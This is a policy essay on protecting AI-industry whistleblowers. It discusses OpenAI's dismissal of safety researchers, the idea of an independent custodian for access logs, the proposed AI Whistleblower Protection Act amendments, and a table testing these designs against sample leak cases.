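Senator Blumenthal's office asked why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything they requested. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the limit, but only OpenAI knew what the other records contained. According to Koch, the company also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

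OpenAI also investigated the three safety researchers itself. Whoever is right about their conduct, OpenAI wrote the rules, interpreted them and imposed the penalty.

Koch says that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", so an employee could not enforce them in court. ABC News reports that the researchers feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. OpenAI replied that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

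A company can reasonably expect people who hold dangerous secrets to be trustworthy. Koch and his co-authors are advocates, and OpenAI's slowness to disclose incidents does not show that it dismissed anyone unfairly. But even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, nobody outside the company has seen enough evidence to confirm it.

The two sides' interests conflict less than this dispute suggests, because most warnings can be made without revealing much that a thief would want. To show that a company skipped a test, an employee needs the test's name, the date and perhaps the name of whoever approved the decision. Cases are harder when the secret is itself the danger. In his letter, Blumenthal also asked how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", technical changes to OpenAI's Astra model, would affect oversight of its reasoning. To warn about such a design, an employee would have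 to describe part of it, and a competitor could learn from the description. In these cases the company has a strong argument for sending the warning to a regulator bound to secrecy, provided that the company doesn't then hunt for the sender.

### Rules for a leak investigation

SecureDrop and the European AI Office's reporting tool already let people report without giving their names. A company could run its internal hotline the same way with almost no loss of security, since a thief gains nothing by sending the company its own secrets. But the company could still identify a reporter by checking its log of who opened the documents.

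An independent custodian could protect people from searches of the access log. No AI developer is publicly known to have one, and neither the main American whistleblower statutes nor the EU directive requires one. It might work like this:

1. The logging software replaces each employee's name with a random code and encrypts the table that links codes to names.
2. The company's security team holds one half of the key, and an outsider, such as a retired judge, holds the other.
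3. Monitoring software works with the codes. It can still block a suspicious download immediately.
4. To learn a name, the security team gives the custodian its reasons in writing. If the custodian agrees, they combine their halves of the key.
5. If a theft seems to be in progress, the company can use a sealed emergency key. This leaves a permanent record, which the custodian reviews the next day.

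Suppose the software flags 40 of 4,000 accounts in a month, and the security team can explain 37 of the flags without knowing whose accounts they are. The custodian then considers three requests to identify an account holder, and the other 37 people stay unidentified.

The technology is available. To stop a single insider from stealing secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting cryptographic keys among several parties at level 3 and requiring two people to open the most sensitive material at level 4. The same methods could stop a security team from looking up names on its own.

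A custodian has weaknesses too. One who depends on the company for fees may approve every request. The company may be able to work out whom a code stands for if, for instance, only one member of a team worked on a particular Sunday. Executives can also guess who the source is, as Halliburton's general counsel did, or search e-mails and chat messages. The custodian's rules would therefore have to cover every search for a source, including searches of phones and messages. Companies could fairly object that the custodian would learn sensitive facts and become another target for spies.

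A written purpose limit would state in advance what the company may use logs and fingerprints for. EU data protection law already requires companies to specify why they collect personal data, but a purpose as broad as "security" could cover almost any leak investigation. A useful limit would allow searches for stolen weights or for secrets passed to a competitor, and forbid searches for someone who reported to a regulator. The company may not know at the start of an investigation which of these has happened, so the limit should also require it to stop, and not use the result, if a legitimate search turns up a protected report.

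The company could also be required to log every search for a source and let a regulator inspect the log. Barclays had a similar duty until the end of 2020, but AI developers have none. Each entry would give the date, the reason, the person who ordered the search, the records searched and the result. Nobody could quietly remove an entry if the log were kept on write-once media. The log could help a dismissed employee prove that the company knew who had made a report, which is often the hardest thing to show, though it would not prevent a search.

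### The July 2026 amendments

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill before Congress, covers punishment of whistleblowers but not searches for them. In July 2026, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues proposed changes to the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), a paper written on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. None of these changes has become law. In June, two senators introduced protections nearly identical to the bill's as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider that amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

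The bill protects someone who reports that a company failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who reports such a danger, however the company responded. They argue that under the present wording, the employee must prove both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, and the company can defend itself by pointing to some cosmetic measure. The change would also protect people who report dangers that the company is already handling well. That does the company little harm if the report goes to an official, who can check and close the matter.

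The amendments would also cover breaches of state AI laws, which matters because most American AI rules come from the states. Gitau and colleagues admit that this adds "doctrinal complications". Federal officials and judges would have to interpret laws that differ from state to state.

The bill leaves out many outside evaluators, who work for organisations such as METR and often have no paid contract with the developer. The amendments would protect anyone whom a developer gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or safety information. Gitau and colleagues point to Sarbanes-Oxley, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later widened the law. One objection is that companies still mostly give evaluators access to AI models voluntarily, and might admit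 fewer evaluators if each one could sue.

Under the bill, a company that retaliated could pay a penalty of up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who retaliated deliberately could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The higher maximum would apply to many ordinary cases, since such dangers are a main subject of the bill. A manager might hesitate to dismiss an employee even with good evidence of theft, though prosecutors would have to prove an intent to retaliate.

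One remedy would be for courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proves otherwise. California's SB 497 already creates such a presumption. An employee who expected to lose their job could file a report to gain leverage, but the company could rebut the presumption with performance reviews written before the report. A company could also avoid the presumption by delaying the punishment until the 90 days had passed.

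Under the amendments, back pay would expressly include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent in equity. Courts could order a company to keep someone in their job during the case. Withdrawing a foreign employee's visa sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation, and the employee could get permission to stay and work in the United States while a complaint was pending. Companies would also be forbidden to discourage reports, for example through a broad confidentiality agreement, even if they never enforced it.

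The draft would protect people who go public if official channels have failed, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The exception for fear of retaliation is very broad, since many AI employees could reasonably cite the dismissals at OpenAI as grounds for that fear. The draft excludes classified information, but an exploitable security flaw or a dangerous laboratory method may not be classified. It would be safer to protect public disclosure only if the person withholds technical details that the public does not need.

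The amendments don't specify who should hold a company's logs or when the company may search them for a source. The ban on discouraging reports comes closest to limiting such searches, because an employee could argue that a widely announced search for a source violates it.

### Testing the designs

The table applies the designs to three situations:

- **Printed memo:** An employee prints a memo about a skipped safety test and gives it to a newspaper. The company checks who printed it, as the NSA did in Winner's case.
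- **Marked memo:** Dana sends her copy of a memo only to the state Attorney General. The memo later gets out, and its wording matches her copy.
- **Evaluator dispute:** A company dismisses a researcher over contact with an outside evaluator, as Korbak says OpenAI did.

The verdicts on whether each design would have changed the outcome are the author's own judgement. They assume that the company followed the rules.

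| Design | Where it exists | Printed memo | Marked memo | Evaluator dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting system without identifying logs | SecureDrop; European AI Office | No; the print log remains | No; the wording remains | No |
| Independent custodian | At no AI developer, as far as is known | Only if the custodian may refuse searches over press leaks | Probably | Perhaps, by refusing phone checks |
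| Written purpose limit | General EU data rules | No, if it allows searches over press leaks | Probably | Unlikely |
| Search record open to a regulator | Barclays, until the end of 2020 | No | Would help Dana prove what the company knew | Would help show why the investigation began |
| Protected contact with evaluators | Voluntary promises | No | No; the law already protects her report | Probably, if the contact followed the rules |
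| Presumption of retaliation | California, for 90 days; the EU | No; the disclosure was to the press | Could save her job, but not her anonymity | Only if the contact counts as a protected report |
| Protection for going public | The EU and Britain, under conditions; proposed in the US | Could save the job, but not anonymity | Not needed | Unlikely |

The source of the printed memo is the hardest to protect, because companies have a legitimate interest in tracing leaks to the press and American law gives that source almost no protection. None of the designs would have helped Winner. Any custodian would have approved a search for someone who sent a Top Secret report to a news site, and the July amendments exclude classified information.

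A custodian would help most in the case of the marked memo, because Dana would keep her job and her anonymity. But the custodian would need to know that the memo had gone to a regulator. The company may not know this, and Dana cannot say so without identifying herself. The custodian could ask the Attorney General in confidence. However, if the custodian refused searches only in such cases, the company could infer from each refusal that somebody had reported it. Custodians would therefore have to refuse weak requests of every kind and never give reasons.

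The presumption would help Dana if she lost her anonymity. If she reported on 1 March, it would cover any punishment until 30 May.

The July amendments would have had a limited effect in the evaluator dispute. They would protect METR's staff, but METR is not one of the recipients the bill allows for employee reports. To claim protection, Korbak would have had to argue that he was helping a METR researcher make their own protected disclosure.

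Clear written rules would have helped him more. OpenAI could have listed which evaluators its staff may talk to, which subjects they may not discuss, and who decides unclear cases. It could also have promised not to dismiss anyone who followed those rules. Anthropic already lets its external reviewers publish criticism as long as they reveal nothing confidential, but that doesn't protect employees who answer the reviewers' questions. Written rules might also have covered Balesni's work with other companies.

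They would not have helped Wang, who says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's e-mail. A search record would have been more useful to her, because it would have shown whether the company began looking into her e-mail access before or after she spoke publicly about safety.
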